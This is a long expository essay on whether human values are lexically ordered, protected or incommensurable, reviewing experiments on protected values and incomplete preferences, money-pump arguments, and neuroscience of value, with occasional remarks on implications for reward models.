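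But a shopper can seem to give food strict priority while being willing to trade it for music at a definite rate. For example, if successive units of food are worth 10, 5 and 2 to the shopper, the first unit of music is worth 3, and every unit costs the same, the shopper buys two units of food, then one of music, then a third of food. With a budget for only two units, the shopper buys only food. Joan Robinson, another economist whom Deutsch and Silber quote, thought that wants form a hierarchy but with "considerable overlaps at each level", which describes this shopper well.

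The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the most famous hierarchy, in which people seek food and safety first, then love, then esteem, and finally the fulfilment of their potential. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the idea in 2011 with survey data from 60,865 people in 123 countries. Respondents reported whether they had enough food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, and felt respected, and also how they rated their lives and how they had been feeling. People tended to meet these needs in roughly the order Maslow expected. However, meeting a need was associated with higher well-being largely regardless of whether the person had met the others, so friendship and respect were associated with higher well-being even among people short of food.

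This counts against the idea that higher needs are worth nothing until people have met the lower ones. It is weaker evidence about which needs people put first when they choose, because Tay and Diener compared people's well-being and did not offer them trades. A hungry person may enjoy the company of friends and still give up any amount of it for a meal.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Asking people directly about trades is a better test. Mayumi cites a 1991 survey about wildlife in New England in which 67% of respondents agreed that as much wildlife as possible should be preserved "no matter what the cost". Only 44% agreed that the money available should not determine how much wildlife to preserve. Anyone who accepts the first statement should accept the second, so at least 23% of the respondents contradicted themselves. They may have been expressing general support for wildlife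 rather than a view about trade-offs.

Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) gave a name to values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied reactions to such exchanges, which they call taboo trade-offs. In one experiment from 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a boy's liver transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated at length, even one who then saved the boy. When the choice was between two dying children, they thought better of an administrator who took time to decide. Reactions like these give people a reason to deny that they would ever consider a trade, whatever they would do in private.

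Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to see how firm such refusals are. In the first, they asked 50 students whether each of 13 actions could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57% of the time. The figure was 28% for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins, 64% for doctors who take dying patients' organs without consent, and 90% for a company that dumps its trash in a river. It is hard to believe that so many students meant the last answer literally, since preventing a war would surely justify dumping some trash in a river.

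When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, students could think of one for about half of their protected values, but they changed only about 10% of their "never" answers. In a later experiment, participants were asked to imagine benefits that would justify an action, but only for some of the actions. The share of "never" answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and went from 46% to 47% for the rest. Thinking about exceptions therefore made a difference, though most protected values remained, and some of the fall may reflect the instructions, which suggested that people could find exceptions if they tried.

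Risk had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each combination, participants said how likely they were to approve the wheat at different probabilities, and whether they would accept it only if there was no harm. Baron and Leshner counted that last answer as a protected value. These are the rates of approval when the benefit was certain:

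| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

A strict priority would put zeros in the right-hand column. The 43% at the top shows that many people who ruled out any harm would accept a small enough risk of it. But in the other 57% of cases, respondents did not approve the wheat even at a risk of one in ten million, so some people may hold strict priorities. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", which fits the people who accepted a small risk better than those who did not.

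Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, tested whether people's answers change with the way a choice is described, something the probing experiments did not examine. They described environmental choices in terms of either gains or losses. People with few protected values responded differently to the two descriptions, while people with strong ones gave the same answers to both. By that standard, protected values are more settled than ordinary preferences.

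### Rules about actions

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues write that someone with a protected value seems to act as if the value had infinite utility. If losing a forest were literally infinitely bad, a 1% chance of losing it would be infinitely bad too, and the person would have no reason to prefer that chance to a certain loss. Hausner's vectors avoid this problem because the chances of losing the forest are compared before anything else.

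But such vectors do not describe most protected values either. A person who ranked forests above everything else would cut down one forest to save ten. People with protected values are less willing than others to make this kind of trade. In one of Baron and Leshner's questions, a vaccination program would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic, but the vaccine would kill some. Participants gave the highest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still start the program. Someone who cared only about saving as many children as possible would answer 999. Across this and seven similar questions, people with more protected values set lower limits, with a correlation of −0.35.

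Baron and Spranca explain protected values as absolute rules about actions, such as "do not destroy forests", not rankings of outcomes. This also explains why people with such values say it would be wrong to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase affected nothing. Among Tanner and Medin's participants, protected values went more often with duties to act than with prohibitions, but a duty to protect a forest is also a rule about what a person does.

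As with Maurice's cowardice, a utility function can include such rules if the description of an outcome specifies who did what. A reward model would therefore need information about how a result came about, because scoring only the final state of the world would miss much of what these people care about.

### Crossing the street

The usual objection to strict priorities is that people accept a tiny risk of death when they cross the street to collect a check or buy a coffee. If life had lexical priority over money and comfort, no check would be large enough to justify crossing. In Kenneth Arrow's version of the objection, as Mayumi reports it, we may place an infinite value on our own lives and yet accept an increased risk of death for a price.

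Defenders of strict priorities can reply that people treat very small risks as zero. This explains a single crossing, but small risks add up. If each crossing carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, two crossings a day for 50 years carry a total risk of about 1 in 270. A person who rounds each risk down to zero therefore accepts a substantial total risk in exchange for many small comforts. Baron and Leshner make the same argument about government policies, since a policy that repeatedly accepts a 10% chance of losing a species will almost certainly lose some.

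They also tested the reply that people with protected values accept small risks only because they ignore small probabilities. If that were true, the size of the harm should make no difference. In their last experiment, 52 people said whether they would allow various harms, such as the extinction of a species or the loss of an unrecorded language. The risk varied from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, and the number of cases from 1 to 125. People were more willing to allow harms that were smaller or less likely, and size mattered about as much for protected values as for others. Ignoring small probabilities therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

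Another reply is that a priority applies only up to a threshold. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa describe a model in which the first utility function can record whether a person has enough of something, such as food, and a second covers other wants. Similarly, a person could insist on being safe enough before thinking about coffee. This fits the way people cross streets, but it implies a jump at the threshold. A person just below it would not accept the slightest extra danger for any amount of comfort, while a person just above it would not pay a penny for more safety. A steep but smooth utility function would fit the same behavior without the jump.

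An ordinary utility function can explain both why people take small risks with their lives and why they refuse large ones at any price. Suppose being dead has utility 0, a person's present life has 0.9, and more money can bring it closer to 1 but never reach it. Some sum of money can then compensate for a 1% risk of death, because 99% of a number close to 1 is more than 0.9, but no sum can compensate for a risk of 10% or more. Baron and Leshner note that people can consistently accept a trade at low risk and refuse it at high risk if the benefit has a maximum utility. Someone who says that "no amount of money" would compensate for a great harm may therefore be telling the truth and still have a single utility function. Only people who refuse even the smallest risk pose a problem for it.

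### Means and ends

People also speak of a hierarchy when they want one thing because it leads to another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this structure helps us learn what people want even though most people never get the chance to show most of their values. De Font-Reaulx has never run away from a scorpion in the bedroom, but does not want one there, and is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't either. We can know this without watching the cousin, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone cares about, such as health. An AI system could infer values in the same way, including ones it has never seen in anyone's behavior.

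The main example is a woman called Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu. She does so because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome o as:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value that o has in itself, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on an outcome x is the difference o makes to expected value through x:

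Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x given o) + V(not x)·P(not x given o)] − [V(x)·P(x given not o) + V(not x)·P(not x given not o)]

The probabilities are Miriam's own beliefs about what causes what. Suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the impact is 15. If the injection itself is worth −2 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 13. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk, and its value falls to −2.

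The sum is correct only if it counts each effect once. If flu would make Miriam miss a week's work, the −100 already includes that loss, so adding a separate term for the flu-related absence the vaccine prevents would count it twice.

A utility function could assign 13 to being vaccinated and −100 to having the flu and rank everything correctly, but it would not show that Miriam values the vaccine as a way to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that this loses important information. If Miriam hears that this year's vaccine does not work, nothing in the list of utilities indicates that the 13 should change, whereas the formula reduces it to −2. If a nasal spray protects equally well, the formula gives it a value of 15, minus any drawbacks of its own. A program that has only observed Miriam getting the injection might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and fail to infer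 that she wants to avoid the flu.

This criticism applies more to some uses of utility functions than to the theory behind them. In expected utility theory, getting vaccinated is a gamble whose value comes from its possible outcomes. The link between the vaccine and those outcomes is lost only when someone assigns the vaccine a number and discards the beliefs that produced it. A reward model's score similarly doesn't show whether raters liked an answer for its accuracy or took its confident tone as a sign of accuracy, so it is hard to predict how they would score a confident answer they knew was wrong.

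People also plan hierarchically, which can cause errors in a program that infers preferences from their behavior. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people crossing a city choose between familiar methods, such as walking or taking a taxi, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A program built on the assumption that they considered every route could infer that they like sitting in taxis. When Cundy and Filan allowed for such habits in a model of people playing a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages, it became considerably better at predicting which page a player was trying to reach. Their model still gives each person a single reward function, and the hierarchy is in how people pursue their goals.

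De Font-Reaulx's account also uses a single scale. It describes the mind as calculating in "a basic currency of subjective value", a claim that rests on neuroscience. The formula needs such a currency because it adds up an outcome's effects on everything a person cares about. If Miriam's vaccination protected her grandmother but broke a promise, she could add the two effects only if they were in the same units. For someone with no common unit, the formula would produce two totals that couldn't be combined.

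## Values with no common measure

Options can't be shown to be unrankable just because the values at stake share no unit of measurement. Some philosophers think that many values, such as keeping a promise and protecting a relative's health, share no such unit, and that this leaves some pairs of options unranked. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea of incommensurability, or the lack of a common unit, to the Pythagoreans. They found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer.

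Philosophers define "incommensurable" in different ways. Chang calls two values incommensurable if they lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better" or "equally good", holds between them. The encyclopedia's definitions are more directly relevant to completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options.

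### The small improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Call the legal career A and the musical career B, and let A+ be the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

A and B are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So the two careers are incommensurable. The comparison needs a standard, such as which career would make this person's life go best. By another standard, such as income, the same careers may be easy to rank.

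The argument was originally about preferences. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 the psychologist Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. It distinguishes indifference from an inability to compare. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of two pots that each contain ten one-dollar bills. A person who is indifferent between them will take whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. The same person may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not create one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, and it remains a gap even if the person has to pick one of the two.

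### Rival explanations

Raz concluded that such careers are incomparable. His best evidence comes from offers that people find insulting, such as a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He argued that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes someone a companion. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be making a mistake. Chang objected that incomparability should work in both directions. People who would never sell a friendship might gladly spend money to gain one, which suggests that they rank friendship above money, at least up to some very large sum.

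Chang also worries that if two options are incomparable, nothing can justify choosing one over the other. Raz answers that someone with good reasons for each career is justified in choosing either.

Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but it seems wrong to call them incomparable. To argue that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable with the next sculptor up the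 line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

The weak point in Chang's argument is the claim about small differences. Mozart is more creative than the last sculptor but not more creative than Michelangelo, so somewhere between the two sculptors a small difference changes how Mozart compares. Chang needs to explain why a small difference can turn "better" into "on a par" but never into "incomparable".

John Broome thinks the apparent incommensurability in this argument is actually vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. If "better" is vague in the same way, it may be neither true nor false that A+ is better than B, and then the third premise is not true. This explanation requires few new assumptions, since we already accept that many words are vague.

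Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He compares a row of legal careers, ranked from dreadful to superb, with the musical career B. B is better than the careers at the bottom, and the careers at the top are better than B. Any careers incommensurable with B would form a zone in the middle, and Broome is confident that the upper edge of this zone would be blurred. For careers on the edge, it would be false that B is better, but neither true nor false that they are better than B. Broome's "collapsing principle" states that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. By this principle, the careers on the edge would be better than B, which would make the edge sharp. Broome therefore concludes that there is no such zone.

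According to the encyclopedia, Carlson, Elson and Gustafsson have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle. In one, two cavaliers are alike except that one has a full head of hair and the other is a borderline case of baldness. Suppose that not being bald makes a cavalier better, and that hair matters in no other way. The borderline cavalier is not better than the other, but it is unclear whether the other is better than him, because it is unclear whether the borderline cavalier is bald. The principle nevertheless implies that the cavalier with the full head of hair is definitely better. If the principle fails, vagueness can still explain Raz's case, but it no longer excludes incommensurability.

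Other philosophers believe there is always a ranking. Forrester (2022) suggests that we may just not know enough to see it. This is plausible for a choice between two careers, since nobody knows at 20 how either would turn out. It is less plausible when someone knows both options well, as with two favourite meals. Derek Parfit thought some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

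Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other, because all comparatives work this way. Of any two people, for example, one is at least as tall as the other, and it would be odd if "better" followed a different logic. But height is a single dimension, while creativity and health combine several, so it is less obvious that "more creative" and "healthier" rank every pair. Even if they do, this does not explain why a higher salary fails to settle the choice, so the view must also appeal to vagueness or ignorance. A rule about the word "better" also cannot guarantee that a person has a preference.

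If the careers have a hidden ranking, there is a correct order for a utility function to represent. If "better" is vague, many functions are acceptable and there is no basis for choosing one over the others. If the careers are on a par or incomparable, any single function misrepresents their value.

However, people's preferences can be more complete than the values behind them. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, A is better than B if rationality requires preferring A, and the two are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one. A person could therefore have a complete ranking of careers that are all on a par. Even if values are incommensurable, people's preferences may still have no gaps.

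### A set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, trace the idea to Robert Aumann, who dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 1962. If U is the set, then for any lotteries p and q:

p ≽ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function u in U

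If some utility functions in the set U give lottery p the higher expected utility and others give lottery q the higher expected utility, the person has no preference between them. If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. Efe Ok worked out a version for options without risk in 2002. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences over lotteries have this form if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable version of continuity.

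Suppose a person scores the careers for security and creativity:

| | Security | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 3 | 1 |
| B (music) | 1 | 3 |
| A+ (law, slightly improved) | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Treating each column as a utility function reproduces the pattern in Raz's example. A+ scores higher than A in both columns, so the person prefers A+ to A. A scores higher than B for security but lower for creativity, so the person has no preference between them, and the same is true of A+ and B.

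No single utility function can reproduce these preferences. If the person prefers neither A nor B, then u(A) must equal u(B). Since the person prefers A+ to A, u(A+) must be greater than u(A), and therefore greater than u(B). The function then implies a preference for A+ over B, which the person does not have. Changing the weights on security and creativity cannot help, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers.

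A single function can still match some of these preferences. Adding the two scores gives 4 for A, 4 for B and 4.2 for A+, which correctly puts A+ above A but also puts it above B. Aumann proved that, under mild conditions, some function always matches the preferences a person does have, but such a function also compares options between which the person has no preference.

Gaps can also be smaller. Suppose the person would accept any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on creativity. At 0.4, A scores 1.8 and B scores 2.2, and at 0.6 the scores are reversed. Adding 0.1 to both of A's scores leaves the gap open. Adding 0.5 closes it, because even at a weight of 0.4 the improved legal career scores 2.3, compared with 2.2 for B. The size of the improvement needed to close the gap is therefore a measure of how unsettled the person's trade-off is.

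Such gaps could show up in the data used to train reward models. Suppose a rater is forced to choose, and picks A over B half the time, A+ over A 99% of the time, and A+ over B half the time. No Bradley-Terry scores fit all three figures. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit puts B about 0.7 above A, and A+ about 0.7 above B. The model then predicts that the rater will pick A+ over B 68% of the time instead of 50%, and A+ over A 81% of the time instead of 99%. A group in which some raters favor security and others favor creativity could produce the same data, so researchers need repeated choices from one person to detect a gap.

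Using a set of functions also means taking a side in a dispute about risk. Let B+ be a slightly improved musical career, scoring 1.1 and 3.1. In an example from Caspar Hare, one action leads to A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, and another leads to B on heads and A on tails. The first action has expected scores of 2.1 and 2.1, and the second 2 and 2, so every function in the set ranks the first higher. Hare agrees that people should choose it, since it guarantees an improved career. But someone who compares the two actions separately for heads and tails would not find the first better in either case, because A+ is not better than B and B+ is not better than A.

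### Whether value has separate dimensions

The table of careers gives security and creativity separate scores, on the assumption that raising one score is always better if the other stays the same. Chang doubts that value works like this. Adding a murder-mystery epilogue to *Pride and Prejudice* might increase its literary merit in one respect but make it a worse novel. Doubling the four most intense seconds of a roller coaster ride might make the whole ride less pleasant. She calls such things organic unities, because their value depends on how the parts fit together.

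Hedden and Muñoz reply in *Dimensions of Value* that balance can itself be a dimension. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If balance is minus twice the difference between the two scores, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100. The second life is then better in pleasure but worse in balance, so it can be worse overall without breaking the rule that improving one dimension and leaving the others unchanged makes a thing better. Similarly, being more willing to take risks does not always make a person more virtuous, but being closer to the ideal willingness does. Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension as a distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and that affects their overall value.

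This defence makes the rule hard to test, because if every apparent exception is a reason to add a dimension, no example can refute the rule, just as no behaviour can refute the claim that people maximise utility over whole histories. The defence also means that designers cannot find the dimensions just by listing qualities that people like. For example, raters could score a condolence letter for honesty and kindness but miss that its most honest sentence comes at the worst moment.

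Two options can also be incommensurable within a single dimension. Hedden and Muñoz use an example based on Hare's work to show that ignoring any such dimension and deciding by the others produces a cycle. Suppose three policies determine whether each of three people becomes a philosopher or a journalist. Let x be a philosopher's life, x+ a slightly better philosopher's life, and y a journalist's life that is incommensurable with both.

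| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | y | x+ | x |
| Ben | x | y | x+ |
| Cleo | x+ | x | y |

Policies 1 and 2 are comparable only for Cleo, whose life is better under policy 1. Policies 2 and 3 are comparable only for Ann, whose life is better under policy 2. Policies 3 and 1 are comparable only for Ben, whose life is better under policy 3. A ranking that ignored anyone whose lives are not comparable would therefore place policy 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incomparability in one dimension can count against any overall ranking.

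### The money pump against incomplete preferences

If gaps in a person's preferences are a defect, perhaps a money pump can expose them. Chang suggested a simple one in 1997. Let A− be the legal career with a slightly lower salary. A lawyer who has A and no preference between A and B may swap A for B. If they also have no preference between B and A−, they may then swap B for A− and end up with a worse version of the career they started with.

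But the lawyer doesn't have to make either swap. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer pump, in which the lawyer knows all the offers in advance. Let A−− be a legal career with an even lower salary than A−, and B− a musical career slightly worse than B.

1. The lawyer can leave with A−.
2. A lawyer who refuses can leave with A−−.
3. A lawyer who refuses again can leave with B.
4. A lawyer who refuses a third time can choose between A and B−.

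Gustafsson argues that a rational person is cautious, and will not pass up an option if doing so could lead to something worse but not to anything better. At the fourth stage, the lawyer might choose either A or B−. Since B− is worse than B and A is no better than B, a cautious lawyer takes B at the third stage. At the second stage, the lawyer might then choose either A−− or B. Refusing at the first stage could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which is no better than A−. So the cautious lawyer takes A−, although they could have refused every offer and kept A.

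Thornley replies that people with gaps in their preferences can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, a lawyer who has given up A for B then refuses A−. In Gustafsson's, a lawyer who has turned down A− refuses A−−, and one who has turned down B refuses B−, so refusing the first offer can lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so the lawyer refuses the first offer.

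Thornley also proves that this policy never makes people act against their preferences, as long as they know the offers in advance, look ahead, and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose someone turns down A and must then choose between C and D. Because they looked ahead, they would not have turned down A if both C and D were worse. So if the policy rules out C because it is worse than A, D cannot be worse than C, since D would then also be worse than A. Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a similar rule prevents sure losses even under uncertainty.

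The drawback of this reply is that it makes choices depend on the past. Suppose two lawyers have the same preferences and face the same choice between B and A−. The policy lets one take A− but forbids it to the other, who used to have A. Gustafsson objects that A is now a sunk cost, which should not affect the choice. The policy also makes people harder to predict, because an observer needs to know what they have turned down as well as what they can choose now.

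It is also unclear how far someone who follows the policy still has incomplete preferences. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes an agent with Petersen's rule as somehow choosing between the incomparable options at the start, then acting as though its preferences were complete. In a discussion of *Why not subagents*, a defender of a similar rule replied that the agent's preferences are still incomplete, so it cannot be represented as maximizing utility. The reply seems right about preferences, since a lawyer who has never turned down anything better than A− is still free to choose either A− or B. But once someone has begun a particular sequence of choices, their behavior may look just like that of someone with complete preferences.

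For people, this dependence on the past may be reasonable. Broome argues that someone who chooses music over a legal career has already chosen it over any worse legal career. They may later disown that choice and accept the worse career, but they cannot sensibly endorse both choices. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, committing to one creates a new reason to stay with it. Careers also require commitment, and someone who kept switching would succeed at neither.

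The dispute over completeness also affects the other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If it is rational to have gaps in one's preferences, those arguments do not apply to people who have such gaps.

### Letting people say that they do not know

Most experiments cannot detect gaps in people's preferences because they require people to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti ran an online experiment in which 639 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or answer that they did not know. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, and paid some participants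 whatever the estimate predicted they would choose in a new question. The estimate excluded "don't know" answers, so participants who were unsure had a reason to say so.

About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up about 3% of comparisons. Participants seem to have distinguished not knowing from being indifferent. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two options the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also tended to be indifferent between similar gambles and unsure about very different ones.

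When the same people had to choose between the gambles, without the option to report indifference or uncertainty, they contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they had that option. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals are indirect signs of gaps, and by that measure 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because one reversal in about 50 comparisons is enough to count. If everyone slipped at random in 6% of comparisons, about 95% of people would have at least one reversal. Stronger evidence is that people reversed themselves most often on the questions where others answered "don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. But close decisions could produce both reversals and "don't know" answers, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate gaps from random variation in choice.

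Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% of strict preferences to 4.0% of forced choices. Including violations that involved indifference raised the first figure to 3.3%, so the effect was real but small. The researchers conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions like these.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), found more widespread gaps. They asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both with the same two prizes, or to let a random device choose for them. About half used the device more than once, in a pattern that theories of complete preferences cannot explain. Some of them may just have liked randomising. In a follow-up experiment, about half of the people who repeatedly used the device were never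 willing to pay a small amount for it, which suggests a gap in their preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), participants chose from 26 menus of two to five real headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could put off a choice, at a cost of £1 or 50p if the computer later drew that menu for payment. About a third of this second group put off at least one choice, and those people put off nearly half of their choices. Some participants may have been paying for information, because they could try the headsets before making a final choice, but people put off choices about as often in a second experiment that offered no new information.

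Among people who could wait, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who could not. Part of this difference arises because people who could wait made fewer choices, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent by choosing at random, the figures were 61% and 57%. The evidence is more persuasive when participants are grouped by how indecisive they were on a personality questionnaire. Among the most indecisive third, 78% were consistent when they could wait and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. We would expect this pattern if forced choice causes contradictions mainly in people who have gaps in their preferences.

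### Gambles, headsets and careers

These experiments are good evidence that completeness sometimes fails, but weaker evidence that values are incommensurable. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the gaps they found to people's beliefs about the unknown odds. A person can be unsure how likely a prize is and still have one utility function for the prizes. But Nielsen and Rigotti found that uncertain beliefs explained little in their experiment. When they gave new participants exact probabilities, 37% still answered "don't know" at least once, almost the same share as before. They conclude that the main cause is imprecise tastes, meaning people do not know exactly how much risk they are willing to take.

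That is a real gap in preference, but every gamble paid in dollars. Someone unsure whether to risk $9 for a chance of $14 may have no difficulty with any other trade-off. Some "don't know" answers may also reflect confusion or missing information. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs behind symbols and added awkward arithmetic, the share of people who answered "don't know" at least once rose to 76%.

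The headset study comes closer to Raz's example, because participants had to weigh different qualities against each other. It also found a larger effect than a similar experiment the same researchers ran with money lotteries, where people who could wait were no more consistent overall than people who could not. But most people would see little conflict of values in choosing a headset, and somebody may put off a decision because it is tedious.

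For everyday goods, a single ranking often works well. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose one or more pairs of gift cards from each of 50 menus. For 72% of them, one ranking accounted for at least 35 of the 50 decisions, whereas no ranking accounted for more than 25 decisions by any of 10,000 simulated random choosers. Most of these people were indifferent between at least two of the options. However, participants could not report that they were unable to compare two options, and if they selected both for that reason, Gerasimou's method would treat them as indifferent.

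Slightly improving one option could distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Cettolin and Riedl found the same behavior when they varied a prize in the uncertain bet, which fits a gap better than exact indifference. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used a similar test in a 2006 experiment, asking whether people would give up a small bonus to postpone a choice between a lottery and cash. Both tests used money, but researchers could also test raters who cannot choose between an honest reply to a bereaved person and a kind one. They could correct a spelling mistake in one reply and ask again. A rater who had been indifferent should now choose the corrected reply, while one whose preferences have a gap might still be unable to decide.

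## Whether the brain puts all values on one scale

People who say they cannot rank two options usually still choose one. According to the common currency hypothesis, they can do this because the brain converts every option into an amount of a single quantity and picks the option with the largest amount. *Under construction*, a 2020 review of research on the frontal lobes, gives the example of choosing a cake at a bakery. The brain would combine everything attractive about each cake into one value and compare the values. It could use the same scale to compare a cake with a magazine. De Font-Reaulx relies on this hypothesis when adding up all the effects of Miriam's flu vaccine in one unit.

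Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they were comparing utilities. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who plays as if calculating angles but may know no geometry. Under the common currency hypothesis, the brain actually calculates utilities, so neuroscientists should be able to find that calculation.

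### Juice, snacks and money

The best-known evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. In *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Knudsen and Wallis (2022) write that people with damage there repeatedly make terrible decisions in daily life, yet do well on standard cognitive tests. Many laboratories therefore began recording from single neurons in this region while monkeys made choices.

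In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad gave monkeys choices between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice picked each equally often, one drop of grape was worth three of apple to that monkey. The researchers compared these inferred values with the firing of neurons and found three groups of cells. One group tracked the value of a particular offer, another the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third just which juice it chose. A neuron in the second group would fire about equally fast for one drop of grape and three drops of apple. The neurons' firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they were not just preparing a movement.

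Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined earlier imaging studies of people and concluded that the main area representing values on a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region closer to the midline. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) summarises an experiment in which activity in one part of this region tracked how much participants valued money, trinkets and snacks.

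*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that such overlap is consistent with a common currency but does not prove there is one. Each point in a scan averages the activity of many neurons, some of which might respond only to snacks and others only to money. Two studies provided better evidence by using patterns of activity to predict people's valuations across different types of goods. But both used only rewards, and a large reward also attracts more attention than a small one. Researchers need to include losses to separate value from attention, because a large loss has low value but attracts a lot of attention.

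Researchers have also electrically stimulated these neurons in monkeys to test whether they affect choices. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Padoa-Schioppa works, the results showed that the offer values in this region are a cause of choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of values without altering the values themselves.

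The evidence from rodents is mixed. Padoa-Schioppa's group disrupted mice's choices by switching off the orbitofrontal cortex. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues titled their study *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, and Miller, Botvinick and Brody give the region's value signals a different role in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals do not need the region for simple choices when they have directly experienced the values. Monkeys with damage there keep their food preferences but fail to update them when their needs change. This suggests that the region matters most when an animal has to work out a new value.

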